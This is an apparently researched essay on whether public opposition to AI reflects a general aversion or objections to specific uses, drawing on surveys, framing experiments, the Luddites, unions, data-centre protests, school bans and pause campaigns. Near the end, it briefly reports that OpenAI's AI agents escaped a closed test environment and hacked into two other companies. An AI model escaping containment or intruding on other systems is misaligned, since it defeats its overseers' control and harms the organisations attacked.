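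Human involvement doesn't always reassure people. In a 2024 study in *Nature Medicine*, Moritz Reis, Florian Reis and Wilfried Kunde showed 2,280 people identical medical advice under different labels. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when the label credited AI, or a doctor working with AI, than when it credited a doctor alone. This counts against the idea that patients object only to AI acting alone. Some may have assumed that a doctor who uses AI pays less attention to them, in which case they were still judging the quality of their care.

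### People who have already handed over the task

The political scientist Michael Horowitz and colleagues asked whether people mind a machine doing something they already leave to others. They surveyed roughly 1,000 US adults in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020 about self-driving vehicles, robotic surgery, autonomous weapons and automated cyber defence. On a scale from 1 to 4, support in 2020 averaged 2.41 for vehicles, 2.37 for surgery, 2.36 for cyber defence and 2.03 for weapons.

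The researchers expected people who used ride-hailing apps such as Uber to be more comfortable with self-driving cars, because they were already used to letting a stranger drive them. Support for self-driving vehicles was 42% among people who had never used such an app before the pandemic and above 60% among those who had, however often they had used one. The difference remained large after adjusting for age, education, politics and experience with AI. It may not come from a habit of delegating, though, since people who like ride-hailing apps may like new services in general.

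Two other results were less favourable to the theory. People without a driving licence, who have to leave the driving to someone else, were only slightly more supportive than licence holders, and the gap could be due to chance because the survey included just 123 of them. Horowitz and colleagues also predicted that robotic surgery would be more popular than self-driving vehicles, since patients already have to leave an operation to a surgeon, but it wasn't. They suggest that handing over a daily task is different from undergoing a rare and frightening procedure, during which the patient may be unconscious and can't take back control.

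People were generally more willing to support these technologies than to use them. In 2020, for example, support for self-driving vehicles averaged 2.41, while willingness to ride in one averaged 2.19. Someone can reasonably welcome a technology as long as nobody makes them use it, and a pollster who asked only about personal use would mistake them for an opponent.

In interviews for *Effects of multimodal explanations for autonomous driving on driving performance*, nearly all of the 41 participants named a lack of trust as a reason for not adopting self-driving cars, and participants wanted to be able to take back control when they felt uneasy. Some also mentioned distrust of the manufacturers, legal liability and losing the fun of driving. Letting people take back control would address the unease and the lost fun, but not the distrust of manufacturers or the concern about liability.

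### AI that arrives unasked

At work, people often have no control over an AI system. If Heidenreich and Talke are right about reactance, that should make them resent the system more. In 2024, Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek of Cornell University published four experiments on a closely related situation, with nearly 1,200 participants in total. In one, participants thought up ideas for a theme park while either a research assistant or, as they believed, an AI system watched them and told them to produce more. More than 30% of those watched by AI criticised the surveillance without being asked about it, compared with about 7% of those watched by a person.

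Nobody in either group had chosen to be monitored, so the lack of choice can't explain the difference. Participants felt they had less autonomy under the AI. That looks like opposition to AI as such, at least as a supervisor, but in another of the experiments the effect disappeared when the monitoring was meant to help people improve rather than to evaluate them. People tolerated the same technology when its results served them, as we would expect if they object to particular uses of AI.

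Outside work, many people feel they have little control over AI. In the Pew survey of June 2025, Kennedy and colleagues found that 57% of Americans thought they had little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives, while only 13% thought they had a great deal or quite a bit. Most (61%) wanted more control over how it is used, up from 55% in 2024. Another 17% were comfortable with the control they had, and 21% were unsure. Over the year, the unsure share fell by five points and the comfortable share by two, so the rise seems to have come largely from people who had been unsure.

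People can want more control over AI without wanting less of it. Even if all of the 27% of Americans who would not let AI help with their daily activities wanted more control, 34% of Americans would still want more control and be willing to let it help. That is more than half of those who want more control.

People can't refuse AI if they don't know it is being used. *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, compares generative AI to a new consumer product that affects people who have never seen it, don't know when they are using it and can't find out who is accountable for it. Few people would trust a food or medicine sold that way. Kennedy and colleagues found that 76% of Americans think it is extremely or very important to be able to tell whether a person or AI made a picture, video or text, but 53% have little or no confidence that they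 could. A right to opt out would do little for these people unless AI content were labeled.

### Personal and collective control

*Personal control* means an individual can choose, adjust, refuse or stop a system. *Collective control* means a group decides whether and how anyone may use a system, such as through a law, a regulator or a vote. Having a human in the loop does not by itself give the person affected either kind of control. For example, if a surgeon can override a robot, the surgeon has control and the patient has to trust the surgeon.

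The experiments mostly concern personal control. Dietvorst and colleagues show that giving people a small amount of control over an algorithm can greatly increase their use of it, at least for one kind of task. No experiment described here shows a comparable effect for collective control. Kreps and colleagues found that support was nearly the same whether government agencies, private companies or users regulated the system. But every system in their study had some kind of regulator, so they could not compare regulation with no regulation.

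Surveys show that collective control is popular. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's survey of late 2024, 72% of people in the UK said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% two years earlier. In spring 2025, Gallup found that 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. These answers are people's predictions about their own feelings, and may be wrong. A law might also reassure fewer people than expect it to, since more Britons agree than disagree that science develops too fast for government to control. Still, people in the study by Eriksson and colleagues were less accepting of organisations' AI when they thought it reduced accountability, and enforceable rules are one way to restore accountability.

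People can control some uses of AI only collectively. A shopper can decline to use a chatbot, but a pedestrian can't opt out of face recognition on a public street unless the cameras stop scanning everyone. Similarly, people who never ride in self-driving cars will still share the road with them.

The two kinds of control can also conflict. If a town votes to keep driverless taxis out, a blind resident who wanted to use one loses that choice. If it votes to allow them, a cyclist who voted against them has had a say but no control over the outcome. Researchers who ask people whether they want "control" without specifying which kind will therefore group together some people who want opposite things. Pew's question has this weakness, although its reference to people's own lives points more towards personal control.

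### What an off switch leaves unsolved

Control can reassure people without making them safer. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer sold $1 lottery tickets to office workers, letting some choose their ticket and handing the others one. When she later offered to buy the tickets back, the workers who had chosen theirs asked for $8.67 on average and the others asked for $1.96, although every ticket had the same chance of winning.

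Drivers are prone to a similar illusion. In three studies with 4,566 people, Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan found that drivers tend to think they are better than average, which makes them reluctant to use self-driving cars unless the cars are extremely safe. This belief gives drivers a reason to keep control, but many of them are wrong about their skill, so their reluctance comes from overconfidence rather than a dislike of innovation or a sound judgement about the car.

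Freedom to intervene can make results worse, too. In the third experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who chose to adjust the model's forecasts without limit were wrong by an average of 20.3 percentiles in the second round, compared with 17.9 for those who chose to adjust them by no more than 10. People who relied on their own judgement alone were wrong by 24.5. The researchers recommend that managers offer limited control to get employees and customers to use algorithms. That is sensible if the algorithm is better than the people using it, but a company could also sell a bad algorithm by adding a control that does almost nothing. People knew about the 2-percentile limit when they accepted it, and they might react very differently if they later discovered that their control had been a pretence.

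Personal control also does not address objections about harm to others. An illustrator who can switch off an image generator will still lose work to clients who use one. A parent who refuses to let a school use AI for their child may still worry about fake pictures made by classmates. Handguns are the clearest parallel in the risk ratings, because the owner controls the gun and the neighbours bear some of the risk. Because settings only affect what happens to the person who uses them, a company that offers every possible setting may wrongly see these objections as unreasonable.

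A wish for control could also come from general caution. Someone who distrusts every new technology would want the power to refuse each one, and would tell Pew so. How people act when they have control is more informative than whether they want it. In the forecasting experiments, having control led many people to use an algorithm they would otherwise have rejected, so a fixed aversion can't explain their reluctance. Those who still rejected it may have had such an aversion, or may have trusted their own judgement more.

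AI experts are much more optimistic about AI than the public is, but they are about as likely to want more control over it. In a 2024 Pew study that surveyed about 1,000 experts, 56% of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Yet 57% of the experts wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives, as did 55% of the public.

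## How far do wording and framing change the answers?

The same people can seem hostile to AI when asked one question and welcoming when asked the next. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,519 American adults, in which 86% said AI would be at least somewhat risky for society and 75% said it would be at least somewhat beneficial. A journalist could write a headline from either figure, but at least 61% of respondents must have given both answers.

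Three features of a question can produce such contrasts: the *label*, or name used for the technology; the *description* of its purpose or effects; and the *format*, meaning the answer options and the order of the questions. Removing the label should change answers most among people who oppose AI as such, while changing the description should do so most among people who object only to particular uses. Changing the format leaves the name and the information unchanged, so it mostly affects which part of a mixed opinion people report.

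### Calling it something other than AI

*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) tested how the label affects people's perceptions of a technology. In its first experiment, 397 people, most of them British, each saw one of ten terms, such as "artificial intelligence", "algorithm", "computer program" or "robot", and rated statements that were otherwise identical. The term accounted for 44% of the variation in how familiar the technology seemed, 18% in how capable it seemed and 14% in how controllable it seemed. People thought artificial intelligence was harder to control than a computer program, and more like a person than most of the alternatives.

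The same people then judged whether the system would do 13 tasks better or worse than a human, on a scale from 1 to 5. The term used for the system made no reliable difference to these ratings. Average ratings varied by about 0.18 points across the ten terms, compared with 1.84 points across the tasks. People thought humans were much better at diagnosing mental illness and machines were better at predicting the weather. Langer and colleagues warn that asking for a comparison with humans may have led people to treat every term as simply "not a human".

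Their second experiment, with 622 people, was about a worker called Chris. A system either assigned him maintenance jobs in a factory or evaluated his phone calls with customers. The researchers called the system by one of six terms, or replaced it with a human manager. People rated an "algorithm" and a "sophisticated statistical model" as fairer than "artificial intelligence". They also trusted those two and a "robot" more than "artificial intelligence". But the statistical model got the best ratings of the six for evaluating calls and the worst for assigning maintenance. The term had no effect on answers to a longer set of questions about whether the procedure was just.

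A dislike of the label "AI" doesn't explain this pattern well. "Computer program" and "automated system" did not reliably get more favorable responses than "artificial intelligence". At least on fairness, people's objection depended on the task. Under all six names, including "robot", they considered the system less fair than a manager at evaluating Chris's calls, but not clearly less fair at assigning his maintenance jobs.

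Those experiments took place before most people had used a chatbot, but more recent evidence on wording is similar. In early 2026, Hou, Hao and colleagues gave 718 Americans several pages to read about either chatbot technology or the systems that recommend films and products (*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026). Half read a version that described AI in human terms, such as how models "think", and the other half read the same content with phrases such as "the mechanisms behind them". The researchers measured 13 opinions before and after the reading, including views on job replacement and loss of control. For 12 opinions, the evidence favoured no difference between the versions, and for the other it was unclear.

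Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026), in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, studied 862 Germans who read an article about a medical chatbot. Readers trusted AI more when the article described the chatbot in machine-like terms. However, those terms also praised the chatbot by stressing its precision and objectivity.

A poll's definition of AI may affect answers more than the label it uses. Many polls explain what AI is before asking about it, and the explanations differ widely. Eom and colleagues told people that some AI needs no human supervision and "can replace humans for many tasks". FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes tests of a much plainer definition, a computer process for finding patterns in large amounts of data. In a pilot survey of 250 people, 21% said that reading a definition of this kind had changed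 their understanding of AI. Respondents to two polls about "AI" can therefore be thinking of different things.

### Presenting AI as a benefit or a danger

For *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues surveyed 1,936 US adults in March 2020. Everyone read a definition of AI. One group also read a hopeful sentence about how AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems, and another read an alarming sentence about how it "could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both sentences, and a fourth read neither. Everyone then said whether they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 to 4, with 2 as neutral.

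| Text | Average support for AI (0–4) |
|---|---|
| Hopeful sentence | 2.59 |
| Both sentences | 2.55 |
| Neither sentence | 2.50 |
| Alarming sentence | 2.41 |

The only statistically significant difference was between readers of the hopeful sentence and readers of the alarming one, and it was small. If opinions follow a bell curve, a random reader of the hopeful sentence would be more favourable than a random reader of the alarming one about 55% of the time.

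Participants also saw pictures of voice assistants, friendly household robots, or murderous machines from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films, or saw no pictures. The pictures had no clear effect by themselves, but they added to the effect of a matching text. Support was highest (2.70) among people who saw the hopeful sentence with the voice assistants, and lowest (2.22) among those who saw the alarming sentence with the film machines. Even this last group was slightly favourable on average. The 16 combinations of text and picture together explained about 2% of the variation in support.

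Opinions also barely changed when people read a short article instead of a single sentence. In *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle (2026) gave 1,151 Germans, most of them employed, a mock newspaper article about robots that work alongside people in factories. The article was either positive or negative, and covered job security, workers' autonomy or safety. Readers clearly noticed the slant, as they rated the negative articles far more frightening. But on a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the robots' overall value at 60.0 after a positive article and 56.8 after a negative one. Relative to the spread of opinion, that gap is about as small as the one between the hopeful and alarming sentences in the American experiment.

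The topic of the article also made little difference to the robots' perceived value, with job security having no more effect than safety or autonomy. This is a little surprising, because in the experiment by Kreps and colleagues, support for AI that moderates social media fell when the AI replaced human judgement instead of assisting it. Factories have used robots for decades, though, so their workers may already have firm views about how robots affect jobs.

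Some of these articles changed the facts as well as the framing. In one version, serious injuries would fall by 30%, and in its counterpart they would rise by 30%. A reader who believes the second has good reason to think less of the robots. Such a change of opinion is evidence that people care about consequences, as selective concern would predict, and has little to do with wording.

### Longer arguments about danger

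People can change their minds more when they read or hear a sustained argument. Hou and colleagues gave a separate group of 97 people excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, they were more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing could make it safe. The evidence that these opinions had changed was very strong, but this doesn't mean the changes were large.

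The readers' views on whether AI would replace human workers, and on whether users or developers are responsible for harm, hardly changed. The readers seem to have changed their minds mainly about matters close to what they had read. If the articles had stirred up a general dislike of AI, we might expect most of the answers to worsen together. This part of the experiment had no comparison group, so some of the change could have come from answering a second round of questions.

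The largest shift occurred at a public event at Harvard University, which included a talk and a two-sided conversation about whether AI threatens human survival. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience's median estimate of the risk from advanced AI, if its development goes unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. People who knew least about the subject beforehand changed their estimates most. People who choose to attend such an event are unusual, and they may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. But the result suggests that opinions about AI can change, at least among people who have not thought about it much.

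### Nuclear power as climate policy

In autumn 2005, when the British government was considering new nuclear reactors, Wouter Poortinga, Nick Pidgeon and Irene Lorenzoni asked a similar question about nuclear power in a survey of about 1,500 people. Only about a third wanted Britain to replace its ageing nuclear power stations or build more, but 54% said they would accept new ones if that would help to tackle climate change.

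The researchers called this "reluctant acceptance" because 78% of the same people thought promoting renewable energy was a better way to tackle climate change, so most of those who accepted new reactors must have preferred renewables. The comparison also isolates the effect of wording less well than an experiment would, since everyone answered both questions and the second mentioned the benefit. A person could agree with it and still doubt that reactors would help.

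Even so, the difference of about 20 points counts against the idea that opposition to nuclear power was a reflex. Many people who did not want new reactors were willing to accept them in return for something they valued. Similarly, in the 2005 survey by Gaskell and colleagues, many Europeans who did not want GM food encouraged said they would still buy it for a benefit such as better health.

### Concerned, excited or both

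In June 2025, Pew asked its regular question about AI in daily life and found five people who were more concerned than excited for every one who was more excited than concerned. Four months later, Eom and colleagues found that 45% of respondents agreed that AI would make life better for the average person, while 35% agreed that it would make life worse.

The choice of words probably explains part of the contrast. "Excited" is a stronger word than "concerned", so someone who quietly expects AI to do more good than harm might still choose "concerned". The later question also specified the use of AI "in science and technology", which may have made respondents think of medical research. In their review of surveys, Dreksler and colleagues likewise found that the balance between concern and optimism varies across surveys, and that many people feel both.

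A question worded the same way each time can still show change over time. *Concerns About Artificial Intelligence on the Rise*, from America's New Majority Project, reports that the share of Americans who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the next survey. Slanted wording may inflate the share in both surveys, but it can't easily produce a 14-point rise.

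Balanced pairs of statements are more informative than either statement alone. Eom and colleagues found that 70% of people expected AI to have harmful unintended outcomes and 52% expected it to have valuable ones, so at least 21% must have expected both. These people would have appeared worried in a poll that asked only about harm and hopeful in one that asked only about value.

Survey questions that list only dangers make the public look especially fearful. Verasight's *What worries people about AI* (2026) reports a poll of 1,519 people in which 86% were at least somewhat concerned about misinformation from AI, 82% about job loss and 81% about bias. But only about 50% agreed that the rise of AI made them feel anxious, and 22% disagreed. A person can be somewhat concerned about a specific danger without feeling anxious about it.

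Such lists can still show that people object to some uses of AI more than others. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski, 2020) asked 891 Germans how threatening they found AI in medicine, hiring and lending. Respondents had no way to express enthusiasm, but they saw less threat in medical AI than in the other two. Within medicine, they were fairly relaxed about AI that recognised a disease or recommended a therapy, and more apprehensive about AI that chose the treatment by itself.

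### Does rating the dangers raise general concern?

The order of questions can matter as much as their wording. In a 1979 American experiment, Howard Schuman and colleagues asked whether a married woman who wants no more children should be able to have a legal abortion. About 61% said yes when this question came first, but only 48% did when it followed a question about abortion in the case of a serious birth defect. The birth defect case probably made the other seem less pressing by comparison. A list of AI's dangers could similarly make everyday AI seem harmless, or it could make it seem riskier by reminding people of risks they had forgotten.

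Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes research and tools on reasoning, ran a study that could have shown whether rating specific dangers makes people more worried about AI in general. In *Study Report*, Travis M. describes how 403 Americans stated their general concern about AI in October 2025, rated 16 specific concerns from deepfakes to autonomous weapons, and then stated their general concern again. Before the list, 55% were highly concerned about AI's effects on society and 35% about its effects on their own lives. According to the report, the questions were repeated to see whether concern had changed, but the second set of answers is not given.

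It does compare participants who saw only a one-sentence definition of each danger with those who also read a longer description with examples. Those who read the longer descriptions were 0.14 points more concerned on a scale from 0 to 4, which could easily be chance. Travis M. concludes that vivid detail does not meaningfully increase concern, but that is a little too strong. The gap is nearly as large as the one Bingaman and colleagues found between their hopeful and alarming sentences, and with only about 200 people in each group, the study could have missed a real effect of that size. Both groups also went through all 16 dangers, so the comparison can't show how the list itself affected them.

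### What small shifts can prove

The results are easier to compare as shares of the scale that each study used.

| What the researchers varied | Gap between averages, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|
| Positive or negative article about factory robots (Brauner and colleagues) | 3% |
| Short or long descriptions of 16 dangers (Travis M.) | 4% |
| Hopeful or alarming sentence (Bingaman and colleagues) | 5% |
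| Ten names for the same system, highest against lowest (Langer and colleagues) | 5% |
| Hopeful sentence with voice assistants, or alarming sentence with film villains (Bingaman and colleagues) | 12% |
| Thirteen tasks for the same system, highest against lowest (Langer and colleagues) | 46% |

The studies measured different things, from support for AI to how well it compares with a human, and the gap between the extremes of a long list tends to be larger than the gap between two texts. But Langer and colleagues measured the effects of both the task and the name on the same people with the same scale, and the task mattered about ten times as much. Ratings of the 80 uses of AI that Eriksson and colleagues tested differed even more, by about three-quarters of the scale. Companies are therefore unlikely to make an unpopular use of AI acceptable by renaming it.

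Small shifts are also weak evidence against a fixed aversion, because the average can move even if committed opponents do not. Suppose three in ten people would oppose AI whatever they read, and everyone else's answers differed by a quarter of a point depending on whether they read the alarming or the hopeful sentence. The overall gap would be about 0.18 points, which is what Bingaman and colleagues found. A group of that size is conceivable, since 26% of the people surveyed by Eom and colleagues agreed that creating AI is wrong regardless of its benefits. Some of them might relent, though, if they had to choose between AI and a particular benefit, as many Britons did over nuclear power.

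Small shifts in people's answers when the wording changes are as consistent with a settled mixture of hopes and worries about AI as with a settled dislike of it. The average American in the 2020 experiment was mildly favourable to AI under every combination of text and picture, so the stable attitude there was not hostility.

We still don't know how long the shifts last. The studies by Bingaman, Hou, Brauner and Silva Luna and their colleagues all measured opinions in the same session as the reading. By contrast, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found that people's moral objections to AI predicted how much they used it up to 19 months later. A better experiment would record who opposes a use of AI, describe that use to them in different ways, and ask the same people again after several months. If the opponents changed their minds and didn't change back, their aversion would be very unlikely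 to have been fixed. If only the undecided moved, or everyone drifted back, a stable attitude would be the better explanation.

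## What do organised opponents of AI campaign against?

Campaigners have to say what they want changed, so their demands give a better idea of what would satisfy them than polls do, since polls usually ask whether people support or oppose something. But organisers word demands to win allies, so a demand may be narrower or broader than what many members want. How campaigners act after winning a demand is often more revealing, and the Luddites are an early example.

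### The Luddites, 1811 to 1816

The Luddite movement began among the framework knitters of Nottinghamshire, who made stockings on frames that most of them rented. Knitters had used such frames for about two centuries. In 1811 trade was poor, food was expensive, and the hosiers, the merchants who employed the knitters, were cutting their pay. *'Engines of Mischief'* (Randall, 2006) explains that the knitters particularly objected to *wide frames*, which produced flat cloth that less skilled workers could cut and sew into cheap stockings. Knitters had long accepted wide frames for making other goods, such as pantaloons. The *Nottingham Review* reported that they were breaking frames "not for being upon any new construction" but because hosiers used them to make shoddy goods.

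Some of their actions were precise. Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots* describes how knitters in the village of Arnold removed essential wires from frames in early 1811 and left them in churches as "hostages" to make the hosiers meet their terms. The hosiers refused, and on 11 March a crowd destroyed 50 or 60 frames. At Bulwell that November, attackers broke into a hosier's house and smashed the wide frames and the furniture, but left the standard frames alone.

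Other attacks were less selective. Knitters later destroyed some standard frames that hosiers were running at reduced wages or with women workers. A reward poster in The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?* describes an attack on five frames at Lenton, all "working at the FULL PRICE". Whoever wrote the poster wanted the public to sympathise with the victims, but if the description is accurate, a selective attack would have spared those frames.

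The movement spread to other trades, whose workers had different targets.

| Region | Main targets | Whose work the machines threatened |
|---|---|---|
| Nottinghamshire, Derbyshire and Leicestershire | Wide stocking frames | Skilled framework knitters |
| Yorkshire | Shearing frames | Croppers, who trimmed woollen cloth by hand |
| Lancashire and Cheshire | Steam-powered looms | Hand weavers |

In Yorkshire and Lancashire, Luddites opposed the machines themselves. One letter to a Stockport manufacturer threatened to destroy "both Dressing Machines and Steam looms", whoever owned them. (Dressing machines prepared thread for weaving.) But a shearing frame did only the croppers' job of shearing cloth, so objecting to the machine was the same as objecting to its use. AI has many uses, so people can oppose one and accept the rest.

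Historians disagree about how much the machines mattered. Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, called much machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot", a way for scattered workers to pressure employers when a strike was impractical. He argued that the East Midlands attacks had nothing to do with new machinery. He accepted that workers elsewhere did oppose labour-saving machines, but even they distinguished between machines. In 1778–80, Lancashire machine-breakers spared spinning jennies with up to 24 spindles and destroyed the larger ones, which were suitable only for factories.

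Randall considers resistance to labour-saving technology the one defining feature of Luddism, but rejects the idea that the Luddites were blindly hostile to change. Kirkpatrick Sale went further in a 1995 book, interpreting Luddism as a general resistance to technology. Binfield (2004), in *Writings of the Luddites*, disagrees, pointing out that the attacks ended after food prices fell, the government lifted trade restrictions and employers made some concessions. The government had also sent in soldiers and spies, so the timing doesn't prove that better conditions ended the movement. Roberts argues that the knitters were responding to the decline of other sources of income on which poor villagers relied, as well as to wages and working conditions.

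The best evidence of a wider hostility to machines comes from Yorkshire, where someone burned two threshing machines in May 1812. People suspected the croppers, whose jobs did not involve threshing, but nobody proved they did it.

In Nottinghamshire, granting the knitters' demands seems to have reduced frame-breaking. On 26 March 1811 a meeting of hosiers recommended a return to the old rates of pay, and after a few more attacks the summer was quiet. The attacks resumed in the autumn, when trade worsened and more hosiers used wide frames to make stockings. People who simply hated machines would have had little reason to stop for better pay.

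### Artists, writers and unions

Writers and artists also complain about cheap imitations of skilled work, and they object that companies used their work to build AI systems. In July 2023 the Authors Guild, which represents American writers, published an open letter to the heads of AI companies. Thousands of authors signed it, telling the companies to "obtain permission for use of our copyrighted material" and asking for payment. Their demands concern how companies build their systems, so an author could sign the letter and still be happy to use a chatbot trained on licensed books.

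In September 2025 the AI company Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The authors who had sued accepted the money, as might be expected if their complaint was about theft. But the judge had already ruled that training AI on lawfully bought books was legal, so the settlement did not give authors the right to refuse such training, which the letter had demanded.

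Paying artists would answer the complaint about theft, but not every objection to generative AI. Procreate, which makes a popular drawing app, promised in August 2024 to keep generative AI out of its products. It called the technology "built on a foundation of theft" and also said it was "ripping the humanity out of things". In the same statement, Procreate praised machine learning, the broader field to which generative AI belongs, so its objection was to one kind of AI.

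Unions mostly make demands about how employers use AI. During their 2023 strike, Hollywood screenwriters demanded a rule that AI "can't write or rewrite literary material" and a ban on using their scripts to train it. The contract that ended the strike lets writers use AI if the studio agrees, but a studio can't make them use it. The writers did not win the ban on training, though their union reserved the right to challenge such training. Britain's Trades Union Congress published a draft law in 2024 that would let workers ask for a human to review important decisions AI makes about them. It would also stop employers from using emotion-reading software to workers' disadvantage.

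American dockworkers came closer to opposing a technology outright. Before a strike in October 2024, their leader, Harold Daggett, demanded a guarantee of "no automation or semi-automation" at east coast ports, which would have excluded a whole class of machines whatever their benefits. But in early 2025 the union accepted a contract that allowed some new machinery in return for job guarantees. Union leaders often ask for more than they expect to get, so the demand may have overstated their opposition. The settlement suggests that their main concern was protecting jobs.

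### Residents and data centres

Residents who oppose data centres usually make demands about a particular building. In 2025, opponents of a large project near Tucson, Arizona, campaigned under the slogan "Not one drop for data", and the city council rejected the project that August. The developer then planned to build outside the city, using a cooling system that needs much less water. The opponents kept campaigning, and focused on the project's electricity contract.

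The developer's switch from water to air cooling removed one of the opponents' stated objections but probably made another worse. They had complained about electricity from the start, and air cooling generally uses more of it. Their continued opposition therefore doesn't show that water was an excuse.

In December 2025, more than 230 environmental and community groups asked the US Congress for a "national moratorium" on new data centres until it had regulated them properly. A moratorium would slow the growth of AI as a whole, even if many of the groups cared only about water, pollution or electricity bills.

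Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that in March 2026, 71% of Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their area and 53% opposed building a nuclear power plant there. So at least 18% opposed the data centre but not the nuclear plant, and between 24% and 53% opposed both.

Few opponents gave reasons that suggested a dislike of novelty when Gallup asked them in April, although such a dislike could produce this order because nuclear power is the older technology. Half mentioned the use of resources, including 18% who cited water and 18% energy. According to The Washington Times (2026), 22% mentioned quality of life, 20% their living costs, and only 14% a generally negative view of AI. If the same share of everyone opposed in March held that view, about one American in ten would oppose a local data centre partly because of a general dislike of AI.

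These reasons may not be complete. Gallup found that 52% of people who don't worry about the quality of the environment still opposed a local data centre, compared with 78% of those who do worry. Some may dislike any large industrial building near their homes. Gallup asked only about data centres for AI, so its results can't show whether people would feel differently about ones that stored bank records or films.

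### Parents and school districts

On 2 September 2026, the two largest school districts in the United States restricted students' use of AI. New York City banned it for about 600,000 pupils up to eighth grade (roughly age 14) and allowed older students a limited set of approved tools. Los Angeles banned generative AI on school devices for all students for a year. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that parents, teachers and students had campaigned for restrictions in both cities.

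New York's AI Moratorium Coalition had wanted a two-year halt to all AI in classrooms. It welcomed the new policy as a "step in the right direction" but had further demands. Martina Meijer, a teacher who belongs to a union group in the coalition, said the policy should "also include high school students". In Chicago, candidates for the school board have signed a pledge to seek a three-year moratorium on generative AI in schools.

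These demands target a particular use of AI, teaching children, and they have time limits. The New York coalition also complains that the city has no measures for evaluating AI tools, which implies that a tool could pass. But it wants tighter limits on how school staff use AI too, so protecting children from chatbots is not its only aim.

Many parents object that AI is untested. In *A growing movement wants AI out of schools* (Walker, 2026), Nicki Petrossi, a mother who co-founded a campaign group, says another parent called today's children "the guinea pig generation". This is partly an objection to novelty, but good evidence could answer it. Janice Jackson, a former head of Chicago's public schools, warned in the same article against throwing out tools that help children with special needs or those learning English.

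The Los Angeles school district blocked ChatGPT in December 2022 and New York's did the same in January 2023, within weeks of its release. Both had softened their positions by the end of summer 2023, but they returned to tighter restrictions after three more years of experience with AI. That reversal doesn't fit a fear that fades with familiarity.

Some of the pressure comes from a wider concern about screens. Klein (2026) reports in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?* that New York announced a screen-time policy on the same day as its AI restrictions. Los Angeles had limited screen time earlier in the summer. Parents who want fewer laptops and tablets in class object to more than AI, but they are not objecting to something new, since schools have used these devices for years.

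### Campaigns for a pause

Campaigners who fear that AI could escape human control want to slow or stop development of the most advanced systems. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI's best model at the time. The letter added that this did not mean "a pause on AI development in general".

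The institute's 2025 statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that more than 50,000 people had signed it. The ban would have no fixed end date and would last until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build superintelligence safely and "strong public buy-in". The demand covers one kind of AI and applies to every company. However, someone who dislikes all AI could also sign, since the public could withhold its approval for any reason.

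Some politicians want companies to slow down AI development together. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the leading developers to work together to "pace the frontier" of AI.

Nobody seems to have surveyed pause supporters about nuclear power, GM food or vaccines. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues asked the same Americans about AI and all three technologies, but in 2021, before the main pause campaigns began. PauseAI, a campaign group founded in 2023, says on its website that most of its members consider themselves techno-optimists, but gives no figures. Yudkowsky and Soares support nuclear energy, but their followers may not.

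### People who build AI and want to be able to slow it

Some people who build AI want it slowed, which a dislike of new technology can't easily explain. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger thezvi). The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They worried that AI systems could take over the work of AI researchers and improve faster than people can understand or control.

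OpenAI had revealed a week earlier that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

The letter's signatories wanted to make a slowdown possible in case it became necessary, not to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford, a policy specialist who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause". Nate Soares accused the signatories of "softpedaling" the danger.

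The signatories also disagreed with one another. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list from the day of publication, shows 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, and 70 comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that survival depended on coordinating to slow the race. Danny Sawyer of Google thought an attempt to control the pace could do more harm than good, but signed because a planned attempt would be better than a rushed one. Will Yager of Anthropic compared AI to splitting the atom, with "both immense benefit and immense risk".

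Signatories were a minority even at the companies best represented on the list. Thezvi quotes a rough count that puts them at about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. They may also have had commercial motives, since international rules could protect the leading companies from competitors, but wanting to protect a company's position is not a dislike of technology. The signatories show that people can work on AI every day, expect great benefits from it and still want the power to slow it down. Their views are weak evidence of why people outside the industry want a pause.

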